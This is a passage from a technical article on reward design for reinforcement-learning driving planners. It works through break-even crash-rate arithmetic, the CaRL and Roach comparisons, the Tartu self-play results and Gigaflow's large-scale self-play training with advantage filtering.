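These scores depend on assumptions, including a 1 km route when a paper gave no length. That assumption matters little for CIRL, because the order would reverse only if the route were shorter than about 60 metres. One of the seven failures was the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, so six out of eight is a fairer count for road driving.

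### The break-even crash rate

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still favour a car that crashes on most trips. On the 10 km trip with 1 point per kilometre, the crashing car scores 5 − C and the parked car scores 0, so any collision penalty C above 5 ranks the crash lower. But if C is 6, driving still scores better on average than parking if the car arrives on more than one trip in 11.

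Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Let p be the share of trips that arrive, with the rest crashing halfway, and let G be the return from a trip. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crashes)) ÷ (G(arrives) − G(crashes))

For every crash there are p ÷ (1 − p) complete trips and one half trip, so the break-even distance is

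kilometres per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

For the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues, p is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.83. The car could crash once for every five or so successful crossings, or once every 110 metres, and still score as well as if it had stayed still. LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward of the nine, with a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre.

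For comparison, the auditors estimated the crash rate of a drunk teenage driver. They took the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, who have the most police-reported crashes per kilometre of any age group, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. None of the nine rewards required a car to crash less often than this for driving to score better than parking. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score the same as a parked car.

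The comparison is rough because police never hear about many of the minor bumps that a simulator counts, and driving a few metres on a crowded street is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so it would still be large even if the comparison were off by a lot.

On the 10 km trip, p is (C − 5) ÷ (C + 5), and the break-even distance simplifies to

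((C − 5) ÷ 10 + 0.5) × 10 = C kilometres per crash

A car that earns one point per kilometre breaks even when the distance between crashes, in kilometres, equals the crash penalty in points. With a penalty of 30, it breaks even at one crash every 30 km. If people will tolerate at most one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty has to be 500,000, as much as the car earns from 50,000 complete trips.

The audit left out discounting, but discounting does not change this result if the risk is the same at every step. Each step then has the same expected reward, which is the progress earned minus C times the chance of a crash. Giving later steps less weight can't turn a positive expected reward into a negative one.

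The designer must still decide what crash rate is tolerable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of preventing one death at $11.6 million. If each kilometre of travel is worth a dollar more than it costs, driving breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km, before counting injuries and damage. Some outcomes are harder to price, such as the fright a passenger gets when the car brakes late.

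### Would the car ever move?

A penalty of 500,000 points per crash may teach the agent never to drive. Early in training, an agent that crashes once per kilometre earns one point and loses 500,000 over that distance. If it becomes ten times safer, it still loses about 50,000 points per kilometre, while a parked car loses nothing. An agent that settles on parking also stops gathering the experience it needs to improve.

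*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence of such behaviour. It compares a driving system that uses vision-language models with agents whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. Those agents tended to stay still or drive at close to zero speed, but parking was their best policy because the rewards did not encourage progress. A more relevant comparison is an agent that received a reward for smooth driving along with large safety penalties. It drove comfortably but was often overly cautious.

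Knox and colleagues offer three replies. One is to start from a better policy, such as one learned by imitation. This helps, but a policy that crashes once every 1,000 km would still lose 499 points per kilometre with the full penalty. Another reply is to add shaping that the designer defines separately from the true reward. Potential-based shaping can help the agent discover good driving sooner, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies, so parking would still score higher than the beginner's driving.

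The remaining suggestion, which deals with the problem more directly, is to start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives. For example, the penalty could be 50 when the agent manages 100 km between crashes and 500 when it manages 1,000 km. Driving would then always score better than parking. The reduced penalty is a form of shaping, but by the end of training the agent is learning from the true reward.

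The auditors did not test this schedule, and it does not make up for the rarity of crashes late in training. A car that covers one metre per decision and crashes once in 500,000 km makes 500 million decisions between crashes. Almost every batch of experience would contain no crash, and the few that did would contain a penalty larger than all the other rewards combined.

### Driving rewards since the audit

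Later reviews suggest that designers still build rewards in much the same way. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many researchers used a single collision penalty, so a low-speed scrape received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Most just added the terms together. Nine of the papers left out comfort, and none adjusted the reward to its context. For instance, the target speed was often fixed regardless of traffic or weather.

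Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity and a continuous penalty that grows as a collision gets closer in time. By the standards of the earlier audit, the continuous penalty is mostly shaping, since a near miss may harm nobody. However, near misses are much more common than crashes, and the penalty arrives while the car can still brake. A designer can keep these advantages by using the penalty in training and leaving it out when comparing the finished policies.

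The review found no established method for validating a driving reward except the eight checks, which it considered hard to apply. Nobody can list by hand every bad behaviour a reward might encourage. That is a fair criticism of searching for loopholes, but comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 studies that used CARLA. The most common reward terms included penalties for collisions, rewards for keeping to a suitable speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre. The review lists sparse and poorly shaped rewards as a continuing limitation, and adds that researchers seldom compare more than a few hand-written versions of a reward.

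It also cites 11 studies that end an attempt if the car stands still for too long. This can discourage parking if the car loses the chance to earn more points or receives a penalty. But if the car loses points at every step, a parked car loses fewer points when the attempt ends early. Neither review compared the scores of crashing and parked cars, so it's unclear from them whether the proportion of seven in nine has improved.

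*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up the same ingredients: rewards for progress and speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes ranking objectives by importance instead of adding them, so that no amount of progress can make up for worse safety. However, a strict ranking that puts safety first may favour staying parked. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an earlier ranked system that set a threshold for each objective, but setting one for safety again requires someone to choose an acceptable risk.

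### A reward that covers two seconds

Some recent rewards look much stricter. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets penalties of 30 for hitting a vehicle, 50 for a pedestrian and 10 for a traffic cone, while progress earns at most 1 point. But the system evaluates each decision over a simulated future of only two seconds, so the audit's comparison of whole trips doesn't carry over directly. A car travelling at 36 km/h that hits a vehicle halfway through a 10 km trip would have driven for 250 such periods. Adding them up would give it as many as 250 points for progress minus 30 for the collision, much better than parking. The training program never computes this total, and within each two-second period the penalty for a collision is far larger than the possible reward for progress.

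The reward also includes a strong incentive to move. At every step, the car loses points according to its distance from where the recorded driver was at that moment. Suppose the car stays still while the recorded driver moves away at 5 metres per second. If the distances are in metres, the car's total loss over the two seconds, discounted at the system's γ of 0.9, is about 32 points, roughly the same as the penalty for hitting a vehicle at the first step.

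This distance term is a form of shaping because it rewards resemblance to one particular drive, and Gao and colleagues hope to replace it with a reward learned from human preferences. On ten difficult test routes, the full reward led to 0.09 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 0.31 without the distance term and 0.83 with the distance term alone. Ten routes is a small sample, but the result suggests that copying and explicit penalties both helped.

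The reward also deducts 30 points for crossing a double solid line, the same as for hitting a vehicle, although most people would much rather a car crossed the line than hit another vehicle. This may matter little in this system, because the car learns its path mainly by imitation and uses reinforcement learning to choose its speed. A system that learned to steer from the same reward might not swerve across the line to avoid a collision.

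### From the reward to the trained driver

A car trained on a reward with a break-even point of one crash per kilometre may crash less often than that. If two policies cover the same distance at the same speed, the one with fewer crashes scores higher. A crash also ends the trip, so even with no collision penalty, a car that crashes at 5 km earns 5 points, while one that arrives earns 10. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely means earning less of the other rewards, for example when careful driving is slower, or when the roads are so icy that the car should not set out.

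In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with PPO and a simple reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A collision subtracted 0.5 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, which comes to 1.5 at 36 km/h. If crashing is the only way to fail, driving at that speed scores better on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 40 per cent of its trips.

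The trained planner did much better than that. The researchers tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen traffic scenes and 1,000 with unusually heavy interaction, and counted the collisions it caused.

| Other road users | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by a policy trained with the same reward | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Follow simple driving rules | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Repeat recorded movements without reacting | 9.5% | 21.2% |

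The planner and its reward were the same in every test, but collisions were about 70 times more frequent in some traffic than in other traffic. The collision rate therefore could not have been calculated from the reward alone.

The researchers also trained a policy that receives the reward weights as an input, so they could change a weight without retraining. Cutting the fixed part of the collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. The part that depends on speed stayed the same, so at the policy's average speed the total penalty fell only from about 3.9 to 1.2. The increase amounts to 12 extra collisions in 1,000 scenes, which could be partly chance. In this test, removing a penalty for getting within three seconds of a collision had nearly the same effect, raising the rate by 1.1 percentage points.

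Scoring becomes more informative once there is a trained policy to examine. If a car behaves badly, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return from the bad drive with the return from the same drive, changed just enough to remove the fault. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward is wrong, and further training is likely to reinforce the behaviour. If it scores lower, the agent has not yet learned the behaviour that earns more reward, and the designer should look at exploration, credit assignment or the training data. Others can't make this diagnosis unless researchers report returns, and only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards did so.

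## Simulator experiments comparing simple and detailed rewards

Researchers usually add terms to the reward when a driving system learns slowly. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a simulated car almost entirely for progress along its route. With enough training data, their planner drove much better than earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning. Yet under this reward, a car that crashes halfway scores higher than a parked car. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven of the nine rewards they scored.

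### Progress multiplied by penalties

The reward at each step is

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where progress is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor that equals 1 while the car follows a rule and falls when it breaks the rule.

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
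| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or turning | Between 1 and 0.5 |

In CARLA the last two factors stay in force for 500 steps, so a single near miss halves the car's reward for 50 seconds.

The episode ends after a serious infraction, such as hitting something, leaving the road, running a red light or standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 for the others. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that an agent early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. An agent that crashes after a tenth of the route earns at most 10 − 1 = 9 points. If T were 50, it would earn at most −40.

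Because the reward terms are multiplied, a stationary car earns nothing, as its progress is zero. If the terms were added, it could still earn some reward for being in the middle of its lane and facing the right way. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), whose reward also multiplies its terms, adds that a sum lets a car make up for unsafe behaviour by scoring well on something else. But when terms are multiplied, any factor of zero removes the whole reward. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the comfort factor above zero, since a car cannot avoid jerky driving early in training.

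### The comparison with Roach

The researchers compared their reward with that of Roach, the most popular reinforcement learning planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up several terms that measure how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values calculated by hand-written rules. This detailed feedback at every step makes credit assignment easier, but it also rewards the car for following the rules where they are wrong. For example, the rules require the car to change lanes at fixed places. If another vehicle is in the way, Roach is supposed to stop and wait, even on a highway, but it often drives into the other vehicle instead.

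Both are privileged planners whose input is an overhead picture of the road and traffic. The test had 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

PPO adjusts the network after averaging over a group of recorded steps, called a mini-batch. Larger mini-batches make the adjustments less noisy and let more processors share the work. The table gives the average driving score over five training runs.

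| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (detailed) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the detailed reward did better, which fits earlier reports that simple rewards are not enough in traffic. With larger mini-batches, the simple reward improved and the detailed reward failed almost completely. The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are too close to show that either is better, since the standard deviations between runs were 3 and 7 points. But only the simple reward worked with the large mini-batches that the researchers needed to train on much more data.

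Jaeger and colleagues attribute the failure to a local optimum, a policy that beats all similar policies without being the best overall. On many routes the agent did not drive. A stationary car scored well on position and heading and lost reward only for speed. If it moved before it had learned to steer, it would lose reward for position and heading as well. They suggest that the noise in small mini-batches helps a policy escape local optima.

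They offer this as a hypothesis, but training may also have been too short. With mini-batches four times as large, the same 10 million steps allowed only a quarter as many adjustments. By the end, the agent had started to accelerate but could not yet steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than stuck.

### Waiting at green lights

Roach's reward also had a loophole. At a red light the rules set the desired speed to zero, so a stationary car received the full speed reward at every step. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to stay put through the green light and wait for the next red, which earned plenty of reward without risking a collision.

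Many training runs eventually got past this stage, but the finished policies still slowed down for green lights. In one example, the car approached at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3, and sped up to 5 after passing the light. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to catch the next red light.

The waiting car could keep collecting points until the episode ended, like the bicycle that rode in circles. CaRL's reward prevents this because waiting earns nothing and the route contains only 100 points.

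### What 300 million steps bought

The researchers then trained a planner on 300 million steps, almost a year of continuous driving, with mini-batches of 16,384. This took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. The driving score reached 64, compared with 31 for a similar planner trained on 10 million steps.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
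| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |

Factors other than the reward explain part of the 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach. Better training settings alone had raised Roach from 22 to 34, and CaRL also had a wider view of the road and 30 times as much experience.

PDM-Lite, the best planner in the comparison, is given the type of each upcoming hazard and its simulator settings, which a real car would not have, and it has special rules for some hazards. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. PlanT learned by copying about 33 hours of PDM-Lite's driving and finished two points behind CaRL. So where a good expert was available, imitation did almost as well with far less data, but CaRL had the advantage of not needing one.

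CaRL lost much of its score by missing highway exits. The researchers had hidden the planned route outside intersections so that the car would choose its own lanes. In a 10-million-step trial, this change and the wider view together cut vehicle collisions by about a third, but route completion fell from 94 to 63 per cent. More training recovered much of that loss.

On a nuPlan test of everyday driving, CaRL scored about 91 out of 100, more than any of the purely imitation-based planners. However, Distelzweig and colleagues found that a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores even higher, so the result is weak evidence that CaRL can negotiate with other drivers.

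An additive reward did better than the multiplicative one in nuPlan. When Jaeger and colleagues added terms for comfort, speed and near misses to progress, in the same proportions as the test's own scoring, the score rose to between 93 and 94. They had also doubled the amount of training, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. In CARLA, the same kind of sum made driving worse. The researchers attribute the difference to how the scenes begin. A nuPlan car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, and recorded traffic may run into it if it stops, so it cannot easily settle into standing still. A detailed reward is therefore riskier when doing nothing is a safe option.

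### Leaving terms out

Other experiments confirm that progress is the most essential term in a driving reward. *DriveVLM-RL* retrained cars with several published rewards in one CARLA town with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. When the only reward was a penalty for collisions, the car barely moved, as in *DriveMind*. It averaged 0.45 km/h on the test routes and completed none. It had collided in only 8 per cent of recent training episodes, but it travelled so little that this amounted to 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 2.7 for a car that was also rewarded for speed.

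With the reward for speed, the car averaged 16 km/h, completing half of the test routes and crashing on the other half. With the paper's own reward, it completed 57 per cent of the routes and averaged 0.2 collisions per route. The paper's reward multiplies its terms, but it also uses models that interpret images and text to judge danger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplication.

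*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that scores possible paths. When trained on safety terms alone, the system had few collisions but made little progress. Adding a progress term raised its overall score substantially, to 82.4.

Extra penalties can still help when they are closely tied to a decision. *MindDrive* (2025) tried penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The stop-sign penalty significantly improved overall performance, which the paper attributes to its close link with "stop", one of the policy's options. That link makes it easy to learn which decision caused the penalty. But the paper reports that conflicting signals within one penalty made overtaking noticeably worse.

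### Around the end of the red line

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners through self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the other vehicles. They used a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put a planner in a real car.

Each car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. It has up to eight of these per attempt, spaced about five seconds apart at the speed limit. Hitting a vehicle costs

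C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1. Hitting the road edge costs the same, with its own value of C, and crossing the stop line at a red light costs up to 1 point. Much smaller terms encourage the car to keep moving, stay near the lane centre, face the right way and avoid hard acceleration. The program draws most of the weights at random for each car and gives them to the policy as inputs, so that cautious and reckless drivers share the road.

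At 10 metres per second, the largest collision penalty is 2 points. The car gains the same amount by passing eight waypoints, which takes about 40 seconds and covers 400 metres. Driving therefore scores better than parking even for a car that crashes once every 500 metres.

On three sets of CARLA routes, the Tartu planners had driving scores between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow, the much larger self-play system that inspired them, scored between 92 and 99. The planner that the researchers studied most closely ran far more red lights and stop signs than Gigaflow and completed less of its routes. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, so collisions account for little of the difference. In Waymax, however, it crashed in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with Gigaflow's 0.43 per cent.

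The researchers examined 110 of its red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which was legal in training, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection. In the remaining 16 per cent, the car avoided the penalty by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving past the end of the stop line, which covered only the lane that enters the intersection.

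This manoeuvre is more dangerous than running the light in the correct lane, yet the car received almost no penalty for it. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising the car for driving through the intersection on red, wherever it crosses. CaRL already ends the episode when a car enters an intersection on red, and it gives no reward for progress in an oncoming lane. However, agents don't always exploit such loopholes. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although its traffic-light reward was very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell.

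The stop-sign violations had a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the reward included no penalty for failing to stop. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car did not need to give way to anyone. In 14 per cent, it created a dangerous situation.

The cars learned to avoid each other. In 63 staged encounters where two cars would have collided at constant speed, no cars collided. But in 59 per cent of the encounters, the car on the main road, which had right of way, yielded to the car on the side road. Both cars lose points in a collision, but the reward is the same whichever goes first.

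### Why a badly ordered reward can work

CaRL's reward fails the audit's test by a wide margin. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes after 10 metres scores the same as the parked car.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with the same fault. Reaching the goal added 1 point, each collision subtracted 0.75, and the episode continued after a collision. A car that hit one vehicle and then reached its goal therefore scored 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked. Yet on 10,000 new traffic scenes, 99.8 per cent of cars reached their goals and only 0.44 per cent collided with anything.

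The audit compares driving with parking, but an agent that has learned to move mostly chooses between ways of driving. In simulation, the safest of these often makes the most progress too. Braking for a stationary lorry delays the agent by a few seconds, while hitting it forfeits the rest of the route, so a larger penalty would not change the choice.

The random weights in the Tartu study provide some evidence for this. Cars hit the road edge more often when the penalty for it was very low, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a modest penalty is enough because a car gains little by hitting the road edge. That could also explain why the collision rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points when Distelzweig and colleagues cut the collision penalty tenfold.

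Very low collision penalties did matter. If both drivers' weights are random, about 19 per cent of pairs include a driver with a collision weight below 0.1, but 49 per cent of collisions involved such a driver. The size of the penalty may not explain the whole difference, because a collision ended a car's attempt only if its collision weight was at least 0.5. Drivers with lower weights could carry on after a crash.

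These drivers are careful considering their rewards, but they still appear to collide far more often than people do. Cornelisse and colleagues' scenes lasted at most nine seconds, so a collision rate of 0.44 per cent is about one collision per 34 minutes of driving, or one every 34 km even at 60 km/h. The same paper cites a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, although that count may leave out light contacts that the simulator includes.

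### What it costs to end an episode

When a collision ends the episode, the car loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The full cost is

cost of a crash = T + value of driving on

The value of continuing to drive can be much larger than T. At CaRL's average speed, a car on a 1 km route completes about 0.046 per cent of it at each step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the future progress of a car far from its destination is worth about 4.6 points. A crash therefore loses the car about 5.6 points, only 1 of which comes from the explicit penalty.

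The future progress lost when a crash ends the episode also grows with the driver's ability. A beginner that would have crashed within another 20 metres loses at most 2 points, while a competent driver loses more than twice as much. Knox and colleagues had proposed raising the collision penalty as the agent improves, and ending the episode has a similar effect without a schedule. The discount factor limits this effect, keeping the loss near 4.6 points at that speed however good the driver becomes.

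In a fairly direct test, *DriveVLM-RL* removed the collision penalty from three rewards and retrained the cars. The three were its own reward, the reward from VLM-RL (an earlier system by the same team), and ChatScene, which rewards smooth driving. Collisions with vehicles still ended the episode.

| Reward | Routes completed, with penalty | Without penalty | Collisions per route, with penalty | Without penalty |
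|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ChatScene | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With ten test routes and three training runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The penalty seems to have added little to the effect of ending the episode. In this experiment, collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were not penalised and did not end the episode, and near the end of training they occurred in 27 to 34 per cent of episodes.

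Ending the episode works as a penalty only if the agent expects more reward from continuing. A car whose only reward is a penalty for collisions has no future reward to lose. If every step carries a penalty, ending early spares the agent further penalties, as it did for Irpan's agent that walked out of the room. Almost 60 of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed end the episode at a collision, and the effect of doing so depends on the rest of each study's reward.

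*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead stops a car as soon as it crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light, and keeps it in the scene as an obstacle for others. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time and replaces the whole score for that period with −5 if the car hits something. Progress made before the impact then doesn't count, so within that period a crash always scores below standing still.

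### Where safety costs progress

Suppose CaRL is waiting to join a busy road and could either go now or wait one second for a safer gap. Waiting loses about 0.44 points of discounted progress, while a crash loses about 5.6. Going now therefore gives a higher expected reward if the extra risk of a crash is below 8 per cent. Few passengers would accept a risk close to 8 per cent to save one second.

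The soft penalties prevent many such trades of safety for progress. Speeding, the most obvious one, reduces the reward and eventually removes it. A near miss halves the reward for 50 seconds, a loss of about 2.3 points even if no collision follows, so the car should wait up to almost seven seconds to avoid a certain near miss. But the program checks only one second ahead and assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed. It does not detect a fast car that is still two seconds away, so the 8 per cent calculation applies to that kind of danger.

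Ending the episode is also a weaker penalty near the destination. A car with 20 metres left on a 1 km route can earn only 2 more points, so it loses at most 3 points by crashing there, instead of 5.6.

Jaeger and colleagues encountered an extreme version of this problem in nuPlan, where each scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished had no more progress to lose, so the planners drove aggressively to gain progress quickly and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this by giving 60 of the 100 available points for staying in the episode, at 0.4 points per step, and scaling the original reward down to the other 40.

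With this bonus, the reward also passes the audit's test. A car that completes its route without a crash earns 100 points, a parked car earns 60, and a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene earns about 50. The drawback is that the car gets a large reward for doing nothing. This is tolerable in nuPlan, where the car is usually already moving when the scene begins, but in CARLA it could teach the car to stay parked, which Jaeger and colleagues had designed their reward to avoid.

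## Self-play experiments at very large scale

CaRL trained on 300 million steps, almost a year of driving. Gigaflow, a self-play system from Apple, trained on a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years, with no human driving to copy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that copies of the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. The experiment shows how far the volume of training can make up for the rarity of crashes. Later studies tested such policies in traffic unlike their training traffic, with less encouraging results.

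### One policy for every road user

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The worlds use eight CARLA maps, totalling 136 km of road, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 versions. Each road user starts at a random place and must reach a random destination, sometimes through up to three waypoints. Merges, jams and blocked junctions arise without being scripted, because so many road users are trying to reach their destinations.

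A single policy controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 road users within 200 metres, along with nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, but not the other agents' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 adjustments to an agent's acceleration and turning. The policy and its critic are separate networks with 3 million parameters each, small enough to allow 7.4 million decisions a second.

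The run covered 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one machine. The researchers estimate that it cost under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 in total.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, cars had to merge from several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps, they left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. Only after 100 billion did all of them get through reliably. Another test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps.

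Gigaflow also gives distant outcomes more weight than most driving systems do. Its discount factor is 0.999, and a collision a minute ahead is 200 decisions away, so the collision keeps 82 per cent of its weight. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep 0.2 per cent.

Discounting still gives the agents an incentive to run red lights, because waiting postpones every later reward. The researchers changed the simulator instead of the reward, limiting red lights to ten seconds in training so that an agent with a substantial penalty for running one could not increase its return by doing so. The trained policy nevertheless waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

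### Reward weights drawn at random

Each agent earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint or its destination. A collision costs

C + 0.1v

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 3. The other terms resemble those of the Tartu planners, which Gigaflow inspired.

As in the Tartu study, the program draws most of the reward weights at random for each agent and gives them to the policy as inputs. In a collision at 36 km/h, an agent with C = 0 loses one point and an agent with C = 3 loses four. Because the network receives the weights, it can learn a range of driving styles instead of a single compromise, and the researchers can choose a cautious one afterwards without retraining.

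Agents cannot see one another's weights, so a car cannot tell whether the driver approaching the junction is careful or reckless. The program also makes up to 5 per cent of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake hard for no reason. Careful drivers therefore meet dangerous behaviour much more often than they would if everyone drove well, and get more chances to learn to avoid collisions.

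Even with the most cautious weights, the penalty for a collision at 36 km/h equals the reward for four goals, so a car that crashed once for every five goals would still score better than a parked one. The trained policy crashes far less often than that, presumably because, as with CaRL, a car in simulation can usually avoid a crash without losing much progress.

### Learning from the few moments that matter

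Most of a competent driver's experience is uneventful. On an empty road, the critic predicts the return accurately, so the advantage of each action is close to zero and PPO barely changes the network. Calculating that change takes as much computation as calculating the update from a near miss. Gigaflow therefore discards such steps before updating the network, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call advantage filtering.

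After the agents have collected a batch of experience, the program:

1. estimates the advantage of every decision, using PPO's usual blend of prediction errors over the following steps;
2. finds the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring plus and minus signs, and updates a running average M of these maximums;
3. discards every decision whose advantage is smaller than 1 per cent of M;
4. runs PPO on the decisions that remain.

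Suppose M is 7, so the threshold is 0.07. On an open road, the critic's value estimate is 3.000 for the current state and 3.002 for the next. With no reward in between, the prediction error is 0.999 × 3.002 − 3.000, or about −0.001. If later errors are equally small, the program discards the decision.

Suppose the car fails to brake for a stationary lorry, and a collision would deduct 4 points and end the episode. Once the car can no longer stop, a good critic lowers its rating from 3 to about −4, an error of −7, which is 100 times the threshold. At the impact, the car receives the −4 that the critic had predicted, so the error is close to zero. The strongest signal therefore comes when the car fails to brake. The blend also passes part of the error back to earlier decisions, and with Gigaflow's settings that part stays above the threshold for 88 decisions, or about 26 seconds.

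This depends on the critic assigning low values to dangerous situations before the impact. Gigaflow's critic did so in the situations the researchers examined, giving low values to cars taking a sharp bend too fast and to cars placed just in front of a faster vehicle. For an unfamiliar danger, the prediction error would come at the impact instead, and the blend would have to carry it back to earlier steps.

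On average, the filter removed about 80 per cent of decisions. Early in training it removed over 90 per cent, so competent driving cannot be the only reason so many decisions carry little information. Filtering raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. In shorter runs with about 30 per cent of the full computing budget, it also improved the finished policy, which surprised the researchers. Without the filter, the score on one set of CARLA routes levelled off much lower, and agents failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their goals in time.

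Gigaflow relies on the volume of simulated driving to produce rare crashes, because the filter cannot create them. If 2.6 million agents each make 128 decisions between updates, one batch covers about 500,000 km. A policy that crashes once in 500,000 km would produce about one crash per batch, whereas a batch of ordinary size would almost never contain one. The method suits problems where simulation takes much less computation than updating the network, and it would help little if each attempt required a real car.

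As crashes became rarer, faults in the simulator caused a growing share of them. For example, some maps had gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide, and the program counted crossing one as leaving the road. The researchers repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs. Without these fixes, the filter would have concentrated training on dangers that do not exist.

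### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested one policy on all three standard simulators without further training. The table compares it with the best of the earlier planners they included.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, long routes (score out of 100) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic (score out of 100) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

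The recorded human drives also registered a collision in 0.61 per cent of Waymax scenes, so many of Gigaflow's remaining collisions there are probably errors in the data. The researchers watched all 187 of them and judged that the simulator's own drivers had made 56 per cent unavoidable, for instance by swerving into the car, and that in another 42 per cent the car was already touching something when the scene began. That left five collisions that the policy caused and could have avoided.

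The five avoidable collisions occurred over a short total distance. The test had about 44,000 scenes of eight seconds each, and the car typically travelled less than 100 metres per scene. That adds up to at most about 4,400 km, or about one avoidable collision every 900 km, which is more than 3,000 times as frequent as one incident per 3 million km.

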